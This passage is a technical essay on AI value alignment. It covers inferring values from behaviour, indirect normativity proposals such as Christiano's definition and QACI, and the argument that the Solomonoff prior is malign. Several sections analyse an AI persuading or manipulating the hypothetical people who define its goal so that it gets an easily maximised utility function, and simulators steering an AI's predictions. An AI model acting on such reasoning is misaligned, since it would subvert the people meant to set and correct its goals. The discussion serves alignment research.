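Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. Armstrong thinks this ability makes the task seem easier than it is. People intuitively separate values from mistakes, but nobody knows how to write that intuition as a program.

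Simple assumptions can rule out some wrong reward functions. In a comment on an earlier post by Armstrong, a reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The assumption that people usually get what they want would rule out a reward function that prefers the stabbing. The reader thought a few more such assumptions, together with labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, might leave mostly harmless candidates. Armstrong replied that many wrong reward functions simpler than the right one would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them amounts to writing the right one by hand.

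If the intended pair needs 300 extra bits, 300 well-chosen yes-or-no answers from Bea could in principle supply them, so the number of examples may not be the main obstacle. But her answers are also behaviour, and π already includes what she would say to each question, so every compatible pair predicts her answers equally well. The answers help only if the designers assume that they reveal her values. The designers must also decide what to do when she is lying, confused or under pressure.

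Designers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice plays poker against Bob and has a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Designers could tell them apart by checking whether she was judging the cards or Bob, but they would need to know which processes in her brain represent each.

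de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes assuming that people value many things as a means to others. Suppose Miriam has a 20% chance of catching flu without a vaccine and a 5% chance with it, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. Being vaccinated is then worth 15, even if she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake. An agent can use such links to predict values that nobody has ever shown it, such as a stranger's wish not to have a scorpion in the bedroom.

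This helps an agent extend known values to new cases. It helps less with finding the basic values, because the agent has to know what Miriam believes and assume she reasons well from those beliefs. If she skips the vaccine, she may not care about catching flu, may be misinformed about the vaccine, or may have forgotten. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help somebody smoke who wants to only because they wrongly believe smoking is harmless.

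The assumptions would have to be very accurate if the agent optimises the result without limit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) accept that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences and study agents whose values are nearly right. In one example, an agent controls a railway junction.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
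|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes and still causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where no outcome is perfect and people don't value all outcomes equally, one wrong value is enough to make a catastrophic goal possible. If some outcomes are perfect and people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic goal requires the agent to be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other.

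The theorem shows that such goals exist but doesn't show that an agent is likely to have one. A simplicity prior gives some protection against isolated errors, because describing a goal that is wrong about one arbitrary outcome out of a million takes about 20 more bits than describing the correct goal. It gives little protection against errors that are easy to describe, such as treating a common human bias as a value.

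## Defining the goal by what a hypothetical person would conclude

People can sometimes recognise biases in themselves that an agent with a simplicity prior would mistake for values. Given time to think, Bea may decide that she would like to swim on weekdays too and that her evenings on the sofa are just a habit. Indirect normativity, which defines a goal by the result of idealised reflection, relies on this ability.

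The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, had more time to think and had matured together. An idealised reasoner can't maximise this as it stands, because nobody has a mathematical definition of maturing together.

### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a definition precise enough for such an agent. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, summarises the proposal. It has four steps:

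1. Researchers put a person in a closed room and record in detail what goes in and what comes out, for example through a screen and a keyboard.
2. The definition models the person as the simplest system that fits this record.
3. It places the model in a hypothetical setting with enormous computing power, where the person can make virtual copies of themselves and reflect for centuries.
4. U is whatever this process finally outputs.

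Part of the motive was practical. People who fear a catastrophe can leave the philosophy to a hypothetical person with more time.

Nobody has to run the process for it to define U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An idealised reasoner would compute it. A real AI would have to guess, but people make fair guesses about what they will think tomorrow.

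The universal distribution enters at the second step. Let D be the record, and let each program q take inputs and return outputs, as the person does. The probability that the person would answer z to a new input y is then

P(z | y, D) = Σ 2^(−length of q), over programs q that reproduce D and answer z to y, divided by Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q that reproduce D.

Using only the simplest model means keeping only the shortest program in these sums. Suppose the recorded answers total a million bits, and three programs reproduce them.

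| Program | Length in bits | What it does with a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the person | 5,000 | Answers as the person would |
| Simulates the person until a date after the recording, then prints zeros | 5,040 | Prints zeros |
| Stores the recorded answers | 1,000,000 | Has no answer |

The program that prints zeros needs 40 more bits than the correct one, however long the record is, so it has about a trillionth of the weight. The lookup table has practically no weight, and a longer record would make it longer still.

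But the correct program may not be the shortest. A program that simulates the whole building also reproduces the record, and if it is 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight. Its continuation might include a cleaner who unplugs the keyboard. An early defender of the proposal listed separating the person from the rest of the world as an open problem, but expected clever tricks to solve it.

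Minds also seem fragile, so a small error in the model might ruin it. In the discussion of *What is paul-boxing?* (the title uses a nickname for the proposal), Christiano replied that this fragility makes a person easier to specify. A slightly broken simulation of a person makes bad predictions, so the record quickly rules it out. Flipping random bits in a computer would stop it from working, but nobody doubts their predictions about an intact computer for that reason.

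This answers the worry only about errors that show up in the record. Suppose the wrong model matches the person on 99.99% of days. A record of a few weeks would probably contain no mismatch, but over 500 years of reflection the two would differ on about 18 days, and one of those might be the day the person settles a question about the value of animals. The setting also differs from anything in the record, since nobody has spent a century with copies of themselves. If the model goes wrong only in conditions like these, the failure is a case of extremal Goodhart.

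### Can the agent influence the people who define its goal?

Let a be the agent's action and d the utility function that the hypothetical people settle on, so that U = d(a). The designers want the agent to choose a, but Wei Dai objected that it might also influence d by getting the hypothetical people to choose something easy to maximise. These people don't exist, but a UDT agent can influence a calculation that depends on what its own algorithm does, as it influences the predictor's calculation in Newcomb's problem.

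Suppose the people intend to choose a utility function that measures human flourishing, and that the agent can achieve a utility of 0.6 under this function. Suppose also that they might first simulate the agent to see what it would do with this goal, and that the simulated agent could talk them into choosing a function that always equals 1.

| The agent's policy | U if the people never simulate it | U if they do |
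|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Work honestly, but persuade anyone who simulates it | 0.6 | 1 |

The persuasive policy is never worse, so an idealised reasoner has good reason to adopt it. Dai came to think this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the hypothetical person is supposed to output.

Vladimir Nesov, whose account of controlling constant programs explains this kind of influence, replied that the agent doesn't control a process that ignores it. The process should therefore take no input and output its result blindly. The people inside also shouldn't run the agent, for the same reason they shouldn't run any other unsafe AI. In the example, this keeps them in the column where both policies score 0.6.

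Christiano thought that the people would let the agent in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. Nesov objected that they only have to give the agent a definition to use. Dai then asked what difference it makes whether the people output a utility function or evaluate it themselves and output the resulting number. If they evaluate it, their calculation has to include the agent, either explicitly or through something like the universal distribution.

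Nesov answered by separating the value of U from the choice of d. The agent has to influence the value of U, or it would have nothing to do, but it should not influence the researchers who choose d. Dai suggested that Christiano saw this restriction as only a safety rule, which the researchers might drop once they understood enough theory. They might then partly simulate the agent to see what it would do with each candidate for d. Dai also thought that Christiano didn't need the researchers to produce a full statement of human values, only a definition that would make the agent rebuild itself as a safe one, and Nesov accepted the point.

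Nesov's rule protects the early stages of reflection, because the agent cannot change a calculation that never refers to it. After that, safety depends on whether the people can tell when it has become safe to study the agent. The designers have to choose people with that judgement, and one commenter had already worried that the scheme needs people with more intelligence than a village fool has.

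### Christiano's later definition

Christiano later defined utility differently, in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Dai asked what was wrong with the earlier definition. Christiano's main concern was that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. An idealised reasoner could reason about it. His lesser concern, which applies to any agent, was that the hypothetical people would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

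The newer definition therefore relies on people in futures that the AI could bring about, where the AI protects them while they think. Someone today can leave a decision to a person in such a future, who can leave it to someone later still. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were helping to define a utility function, because their lives would be just like those of people who will really exist.

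Dai doubted that this would be easier for the AI. The chain might end with someone in a very improbable future, and an AI can gain power without being able to predict such futures. Dai also asked how anyone would get that person's opinion about the present. Copying them into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the hypothetical people that Christiano wanted to avoid.

Christiano's answer was to ask people only what they want for their own future. If the AI can't deliver it as well as it could have from some other starting point, that counts against the path that led there, and the AI takes a different path. But Christiano admitted that a strong form of this probably fails. Someone may grow wiser and realise that a past decision was a mistake. If they report it, the AI will avoid that past and they will never exist, so they may prefer to say that all is well.

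### QACI: asking a question in the past

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, developed another approach, called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which returns to a precise mathematical definition. It finds a real person in the past and works out how they would have answered a different question, rather than fitting a model to a record. Leake and Persson published the mathematics in 2023, and Leake explains the reason for each part in a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*.

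Before launching the AI, the researchers generate a random file of perhaps several gigabytes, and a person reads it straight away. If it looks random, the person does nothing. If it contains a question, they spend about a week on it and save their answer in another file. The chance that a random file begins with a particular 50-character question is 2^(−400), so in reality the person will do nothing. The AI's goal depends on the answer they would have saved if the file had contained a question.

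The definition involves replacing one file with another, which a toy world can illustrate. If the complete state of the world is the tape 10110110 and the first four bits are the file, a program f splits the tape into the file, 1011, and everything else, 0110. A program g joins a file and everything else back into a tape. When the question is 0001, g joins it to 0110 to give 00010110, and the world then runs from that state.

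The full definition works in the same way:

1. Each possible starting state of a universal quantum computer is a hypothesis about the world, and simpler states get more weight. The computer runs each one forward.
2. The definition considers all pairs of programs f and g that can find the random file in a state of the world and replace it with any other file of the same length. It weights each pair by simplicity and gives less weight to pairs that take longer to run.
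3. It uses g to insert a question such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the file.
4. It runs the altered world forward and looks for an answer with a valid signature, a string that an expensive function calculates.
5. It reads the answer as formal mathematics. A usable answer gives a score to every action the AI could take.
6. It combines the scores from all the hypotheses by weight. The AI returns one action, such as a computer command, and halts.

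The first part of the definition gives the state of the world after n steps a weight proportional to 1/n². At step 10^60 this is about 2^(−399), roughly the penalty for specifying a 399-bit address. Halving the weight at every step would instead give 2^(−10^60), leaving any world as old as ours with practically no weight. Leake chose 1/n² because it is simple, falls slowly enough to avoid this, and still has a finite sum.

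Most of the other details protect against a particular error.

| Clause | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Simpler locating programs get more weight | A program that contains the file instead of finding it in the world. For a file of four gigabytes, this costs 32 billion bits |
| The altered world must share as much of its past as possible with the real one | A g that inserts the question into a completely different world |
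| The programs that find the question and the answer can share information at no extra cost | Finding the question in a computer's memory but the "answer" in a pattern of dust |
| The question must come between two large data files, which might contain a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's code | Finding a matching file in the wrong world or at the wrong time |
| Answers must carry a signature that takes longer to compute than the locating programs can afford | Counting stray data as an answer, or a locating program that invents one |
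| Only the earliest matching states count | Later AIs that fill the future with forged answers |
| The person answers before the AI's launch | An AI that manipulates or threatens the person |

Some of these protections assume a limited AI. Leake and Persson require a signature function that the AI can't feasibly compute, for example because computing it requires a quantum computer and the AI runs on an ordinary one. An idealised reasoner can compute any such function, so the signature then only excludes stray data and short-cuts in the locating programs. The rule about the earliest states has to stop forgeries by itself.

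Other errors remain even with all the clauses in place. Leake's list of open problems includes someone launching an unsafe AI during the hypothetical week and distant superintelligences forging the files to take control of the definition.

A week is not long enough to settle ethics, so the person can answer with a mathematical expression that contains a further question. The new question goes to the same person in the same week, along with notes from the earlier attempt. The expression can also contain a calculation of any length, and the next version of the person reads the result. This gives the person the unlimited computer of the 2012 proposal without anyone simulating a special room.

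A long chain of questions needs several copies of the person working on each question, in case one has an accident. Suppose each question takes a week, and each week has a 1% chance of going wrong, for example because a truck hits the person. With one copy, a chain of 1,000 weeks, about 19 years of thought, succeeds with a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If each question goes to three copies whose accidents are independent, and one good answer is enough, the chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. Copies do not help with a mistake that the person makes every week, because all three will make it.

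The person will also know that they are hypothetical, since a real random file would never contain a question. Christiano's later definition is meant to avoid this. Leake considers whether the discovery might drive somebody mad, and answers that some people understand the situation well enough to act sensibly, by trying to help the real world in which they are being consulted. The designers would have to choose such a person without being able to test how they would react.

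QACI also leaves the dispute between Dai and Nesov unresolved. It follows Nesov's rule at first, because the definition takes no input from the AI. But a person who can request any calculation can request an exact simulation of the AI, and that simulation gives the AI its route to d.

### Averaging over wrong answers

Leake expects some of QACI's locating programs to find the wrong thing, but hopes that harmless mistakes will average out, since there is no reason for a file found in a random place to favour any particular action. Averaging works less well when an agent searches many actions, because the optimizer's curse applies here too. Suppose the correct scoring function has half the weight, and 100 wrong ones share the other half equally. If the wrong functions give each action independent random scores between 0 and 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.029. Among a million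 actions, the luckiest will have an average about 0.14 above the mean. The agent could therefore prefer it to an ordinary action whose correct score is almost 0.14 higher.

Deliberate mistakes don't average out. If the correct function scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2, while every captured function scores A at 0 and B at 1, the correct function needs at least 59% of the weight for A to have the higher average. Leake suggests replacing the average with a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, but leaves the choice of rule open.

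### Does indirection remove the proxy?

Many designers would say that V just *is* what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Even on that view, the definition contains a stand-in for the person, one for the ideal setting and one for the end of reflection. Write c(p, s, t) for the utility function that person p reaches in setting s after time t. Let p′ be the model of the person and s* the ideal setting. For any outcome, if all the functions share a scale,

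U − V = [c(p′, s, t) − c(p, s, t)] + [c(p, s, t) − c(p, s*, t)] + [c(p, s*, t) − V].

The brackets contain the errors from the model, the setting and the stopping point, and the discrepancy E is their sum.

Designing the model involves more ethical choices than it seems to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so the designers might leave hunger out. But people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. Every simplification of the brain or body is therefore a decision about what matters to moral reasoning. QACI largely avoids this problem because it uses a whole person in their own world, where they still get hungry and eat.

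QACI still requires the designers to choose the person. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* drew a question about diamonds, and the reply shows why that choice matters. Telling an AI to make diamonds requires a definition of diamonds that works in any physics, which is the problem Slepnev had with paperclips. QACI only has to find data that a person produced, and it lets that person decide what the AI does, so the AI would make diamonds if that person wanted them above all else.

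Even after choosing a person, the designers must choose which version of that person counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain content. If he became one, he would want the AI always to show him such content, even if he later stopped believing it. The paper argues that deciding which Bob counts is a normative choice, even though many people would dismiss the later Bob's wishes because the AI produced them, and that this choice also determines which kinds of influence the AI should use. Someone who reflected for centuries could change far more than Bob, and the designers have to decide in advance which of those changes are improvements.

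*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about ethics for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about running times. If the person's views eventually settle, any late enough stopping point will do, though the views they settle on might depend on the setting. QACI lets the person end the process by beginning an answer with an agreed phrase, so the designers don't have to choose a number of years, but an overconfident person will stop too early.

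Even with unlimited time, this person may also reach a conclusion that differs from V. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and reach another answer. The designers could combine many people's conclusions, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but then they would have to choose a rule for combining them.

Indirection therefore moves the proxy into the definition of the process, but this can still make E much smaller. If designers leave beauty off a list of values, an agent that maximises the list will never add it, whereas a hypothetical person who reads the list can notice the omission. Christiano similarly argues in the discussion of *What is paul-boxing?* that a rough model of a human mind is a poor source of a complete statement of values, but may be good enough to produce an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", along with the advice to ask them when the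 time comes. Many slightly different models would give that instruction, so errors in the model matter less.

People disagree about how much the designers can leave to the process. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers delegating the choice of a decision theory and points out that people must first trust the system enough to let it choose. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano sees some reason to study decision theory anyway but isn't convinced that an AI couldn't take over the work. For values, the designers need a person and a setting good enough that the person would recognise and correct the remaining mistakes. This requirement is weaker than having to state V correctly, but nobody can run the process to check that it is met.

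The last objection to the proposal in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is Goodhart's law. The post argues that if reflection stops at a utility function close but not equal to the right one, maximising it will have extremely different results from maximising the right one. It also considers a hopeful reply, that the right function might stand out so clearly that almost anyone who reflects for long enough will find it, but concludes that this is too uncertain to bet the future on.

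The argument is too strong as a general claim, because a proxy can be wrong about many outcomes and still rank the best one first, as with the robot that has time to clean every room. But an idealised reasoner searches every outcome it can reach, and the hypothetical people can't inspect them all. They at least know about Goodhart's law and can choose a goal that leaves later decisions to living people, whereas the designer of a happiness string has to get the string right before the agent starts.

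## Hypotheses containing agents who steer the prediction

The people in an indirect definition can correct their designers' mistakes only if the definition actually simulates them. Christiano saw reasons to doubt that such a definition would do so before he proposed his own version. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers attempts to define a person mathematically as the simplest explanation of their behaviour.

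If the laws of physics are short and deterministic, the shortest program that reproduces a person's typing may simulate the whole universe from its beginning and output what happens at one keyboard. Such a program would not give the designers a model of the person alone.

Somebody with far more computing power might also be simulating the person. If the shortest program that predicts the person's answers does so by modelling the simulator's world, the simulator can change those answers by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. Finally, a person who realises that others will use their behaviour to define something can change that behaviour to influence the definition. Changing the measure of complexity may remove one of these hazards, but Christiano saw no ready solution to all of them.

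### The argument that the universal distribution is malign

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano developed the hazard from simulators into an argument about the universal distribution in general. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out in more detail. It has four premises:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. Some of the inhabitants want to influence people in other worlds who make decisions with the universal distribution.
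3. They can do this cheaply, by controlling places in their own world that have short addresses.
4. For important decisions, the programs that contain them outweigh the intended program.

Suppose the inhabitants of such a world learn its physics and notice that it is simple. They realise that short programs read strings out of their world, so their behaviour affects those strings' weights. They simulate other worlds until they find someone about to feed a record D into the universal distribution and act on the continuation. They write D, followed by a continuation that suits them, at a place with a short address. The program that simulates their world and reads from this address reproduces D perfectly, so the user keeps it as a hypothesis. It is a malign hypothesis, meaning a high-weight program containing agents who shape its predictions to influence whoever uses them.

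Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify such a world. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. A pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, and one of 12 cells copies itself in a variant of the game, but nobody has found a small pattern that produces intelligent life.

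### Why the detour can be shorter

A program that simulates another world, whose inhabitants simulate ours, need not be longer than one that simulates ours directly. Xu shows why with an invented programming language that is identical to Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type exec with every letter repeated and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

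The following lengths are invented, but they show where a malign hypothesis could save bits. The designers want a program that continues the record of one person's typing.

| What the program must specify | Intended program | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 100 | 130 |
| The address to read | 400 | 60 |
| That the inhabitants choose to interfere (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
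| That they imitate this record, out of 2^100 worth imitating | – | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 300 |

The malign hypothesis has 2^200 times the weight of the intended program, however long the record is.

The intended program has to specify one keyboard out of everything in our universe. A program that simulates the other world can be shorter because it leaves out this specification, since that world's inhabitants can find the keyboard by working out which keyboards matter. That takes an enormous amount of computation, but the universal distribution weights programs only by their length.

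The inhabitants can also ignore users they cannot influence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine on which the inhabitants' own world has a short program, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves another 10 bits. Writers on the subject call this saving the "anthropic update".

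The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the inhabitants could control only places with 270-bit addresses, the malign hypothesis would take 510 bits, and the intended program would have about 1,000 times its weight. Xu also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with the million bytes or more of information in the observations behind an important decision. This comparison doesn't favour either side, because every program that fits the observations, including the intended one, must supply that information.

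A program that simulates a person until a certain date and then prints zeros must be longer than one that simulates the person throughout, because its code has to contain the date. One might object that any program that predicts correctly and then misleads must likewise be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the code of a malign hypothesis contains no such date. It specifies only a world and an address, and the world's inhabitants decide when to mislead.

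### Can the inhabitants know which address counts?

In 2021, Michael Cohen objected to the third premise. The program can be thought of as a machine with work tapes, on which it simulates the world, and an output tape that it can write on but never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants of the simulated world can't observe what the machine outputs. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. So building a monument at some special place is no more likely to produce the output the inhabitants want than anything else they could do.

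Cohen added that a simple, conspicuous place is an especially bad guess for where the output comes from, because a much simpler machine could probably have produced that output without simulating the rest of the world. Inhabitants who want their program to keep matching somebody's data should carry on as usual, because what they have been doing has worked so far.

Christiano answered that the inhabitants can guess the address, and that only the programs in which they guess correctly need enough weight. The intended program also depends on one address out of many, and ordinary cameras aren't designed to make their images easy to read out of the laws of physics. But the inhabitants can choose the places that are easiest to read, and can use many at once. Christiano's examples include star-sized clumps of matter, unusually high-energy particles and a quadrillion cameras.

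The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't protect the user either. Suppose the inhabitants send the record as a stream of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round reverses every bit, so it contradicts the record at once and the user discards it. The program that reads them correctly matches the record and makes the prediction the inhabitants wanted. Specifying which reading to use takes one bit, but the intended program needs a similar bit for its camera.

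Cohen and Christiano then discussed numbers. Cohen estimated how many bits each step would take, with wide ranges around every figure.

| Step | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life evolves | 18 |
| The program has not started its output by then | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess a working address | 40 |
| They decide to imitate records behind important decisions | 15 |
| They later mislead the user | 5 |
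| Total | 96 |

Cohen compared this with a program that has no scheming inhabitants. It searches possible worlds for data that important decisions depend on, and outputs what it finds. Cohen estimated that this search would add 30 bits to the program's length, which would give it 2^66 times as much weight as the program with schemers. Christiano replied that if a program can search for important data, a simpler one can probably search for signals that somebody made to be found. Cohen then lowered the estimate for the address from 40 bits to 25, which still gives the program without schemers much more weight.

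Christiano's answer refutes the claim that steering is impossible, because the inhabitants only need a better chance than an ordinary camera has. It doesn't show that malign hypotheses dominate, which depends on the lengths of programs nobody has written.

Timing raises a similar problem. The inhabitants evolve long after the first step, so they can control what the program reads only if it starts reading late. But the intended program also has to specify a late starting time, because it can't start reading until somebody builds the keyboard. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, and the inhabitants can wait for a time step numbered by one of them.

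### Would anybody bother?

Even if a civilisation can steer the prediction, doing so takes resources that it could use at home. Christiano suggests that it could decide at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying. This lowers the weight of the hypothesis by only about 7 bits. If malign hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program, they account for 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their weight only reduces this to 99.8%.

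Cohen thought this was a strange way to make decisions. If a pair of shoes costs $100 and you don't think it's worth that, buying it with 1% probability is no better a deal. The objection holds if influence grows in proportion to weight. In Christiano's example, though, influence hardly depends on weight, so a civilisation can use a hundredth of the resources and keep most of the benefit.

Civilisations with different aims might also cancel one another out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest interested world may have most of the influence on a given decision. Xu also argues that if a hundred worlds have equal weight, their civilisations could each act with a 1% chance, so they would rarely interfere with one another. This assumes the civilisations can coordinate without communicating.

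### Computable agents and an uncomputable distribution

Worlds inside programs are computable, but the universal distribution isn't. In 2024 a critic argued that this undermines the whole idea that agents in those worlds could steer predictions. The agents can't calculate the distribution or simulate anyone who uses it exactly, so they could influence it but wouldn't know how best to do so. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs and give negligible weight to theirs, which are extremely slow because they must simulate a universe before outputting anything.

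A defender replied that people often predict a process they couldn't carry out themselves. One of a government's ten expert advisers can guess which signals the officials will trust without simulating the officials or the other nine. Similarly, chess programs choose good moves even when they model later moves very crudely.

The critic answered that small errors can have large effects. For example, a calculation that leaves out the thin layer of slow air around an aircraft's wing gets the forces on the wing wrong. Here the inhabitants approximate a user who is approximating them, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. Different approximations may also disagree, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out.

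Theorists can avoid some of these paradoxes with a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. One participant in the discussion suspected that messages sent through such a device would turn into random noise. Another disagreed, arguing that if only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent with the device's answers, knowing which two already gives 99 bits of information.

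The critic's objection is strongest against real AI systems, which have to use approximations. It is weaker against an idealised reasoner whose goal depends on a record. The person finishes typing before anyone switches the agent on, so if our physics is computable, the inhabitants can calculate the record exactly. They then only have to write down the record and the continuation they prefer, which doesn't require calculating the universal distribution.

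The same difference affects another of the critic's arguments. If everyone who might manipulate the distribution also relies on it, they would all be better off if nobody manipulated it, so civilisations that reason alike might all refrain. But an idealised reasoner uses the exact distribution from outside every computable world, so the inhabitants of those worlds can manipulate the reasoner without being manipulated in return.

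### What changed Wyeth's mind

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on missing probabilities, used to reject the argument. Wyeth's view was that if the universal distribution is a correct way to reason, and it gives a high probability to a simulation whose owners interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too, rather than treat it as an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) explains why this no longer seems right to Wyeth.

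Anyone who makes predictions in our universe knows that a brain or computer in that universe is making them. The universal distribution doesn't include this knowledge, so before any data arrive, they could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A program for the real world therefore needs bits to specify an inhabited planet and a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. A program that contains simulators doesn't need most of these bits, because the simulators are interested only in decision-makers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines related failures of AIXI.

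Wyeth calls the user's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. Wei Dai had argued that if the two have the same laws and similarly simple starting conditions, a simulated copy of Predictoria should have about the same weight as the real one. A trillion copies together would then easily outweigh the real Predictoria. Picking one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, but picking a planet out of a universe takes many bits too, so the copies aren't obviously at a disadvantage.

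Wyeth now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". For the argument to work, Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have vast computing power. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other mathematical worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with rivals. Predictoria has to be computable, with inhabitants who can reason about Adversaria.

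A program for an altered simulation also has to specify, at least indirectly, when the alteration happens, and only a few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 2,048 moments have descriptions of 10 bits or less. As more of these moments pass without incident, the user has less reason to expect interference from Adversaria. Dai replies that simulators can restart their simulations from the present state of the real world, so their total weight needn't fall. In any case, the reassurance comes slowly, and too late for somebody who uses the distribution only once.

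### Why better inference may not help

This is adversarial Goodhart failure, because somebody other than the user exploits the user's reliance on the proxy. An insurer lives in the same world as the people who cheat it with their fitness trackers, so it can inspect the trackers or change the rules. The user of the universal distribution can't inspect Adversaria, and its inhabitants can prepare for any rule they can predict.

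A longer record exposes most accidental errors in a model of a person, but a malign hypothesis predicts correctly until its inhabitants choose to introduce an error. They do so when the stakes are high enough to give them a reason to interfere, so tests on unimportant questions won't reveal the problem.

More computation can make the problem worse. A crude approximation that stops each program after a trillion steps never reaches the point where life evolves in a simulated world. An idealised reasoner waits for every program that eventually produces an answer, so it gives malign hypotheses their full weight.

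This suggests penalising slow programs. Xu describes a "speed prior" that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs a million times longer than another gets a penalty only about 20 bits larger. In the keyboard example, this would barely reduce the malign hypothesis's 200-bit lead. The penalty would help more if the designers had a short program that simulated only the person and finished quickly.

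*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a speed prior would probably not be enough, because a compact program could reason abstractly about simulators' likely behaviour instead of simulating their whole world. The post also considers a reasoner that knows it is running on a computer. This knowledge would correct the mistake Wyeth identified, but aliens could still run many such reasoners, feed them the user's data and choose what comes next. They wouldn't need simulations, because they could build real planets that look like Earth and influence events there with tiny machines.

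Xu also suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using precise details of history as the source of randomness. If the inhabitants can't predict which machine a user will choose, they can't concentrate on users whose machine favours their world. This approach fails if the inhabitants can simulate our history accurately, or if different worlds can agree to share the influence.

The problem may not be limited to the universal distribution. According to a review under Xu's article, it arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and is clever enough to work out which civilisations might be simulating it. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's method.

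### Predictions and goals

Malign hypotheses can mislead an agent that only makes predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a predictor that comes to believe its training data were generated in a simulation. It may then predict that the simulators will suddenly alter the world, and whoever runs the simulations can influence almost anything it predicts.

A user who can compare predictions with what actually happens can discard a malign hypothesis once it gives a wrong answer. If the intended program is 500 bits long, Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared error to about 173. Most predictions in a long series therefore have to be good, though the errors could still include a disaster. A designer who uses the distribution to define a goal asks for one continuation and never compares it with what the person would really have said, so a single false answer is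 enough to make the goal wrong.

An agent that already has V can also protect itself by comparing the stakes in each case. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation. Working honestly is worth a million units more than obeying the simulators if it is in the real world, while obeying is worth 100 units more if it is in a simulation. The expected gain from honest work is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the expected gain from obedience is about 100. The agent therefore works honestly, even though it thinks the simulation is far more likely. Simulators could change this result by promising a large enough reward, unless V is bounded.

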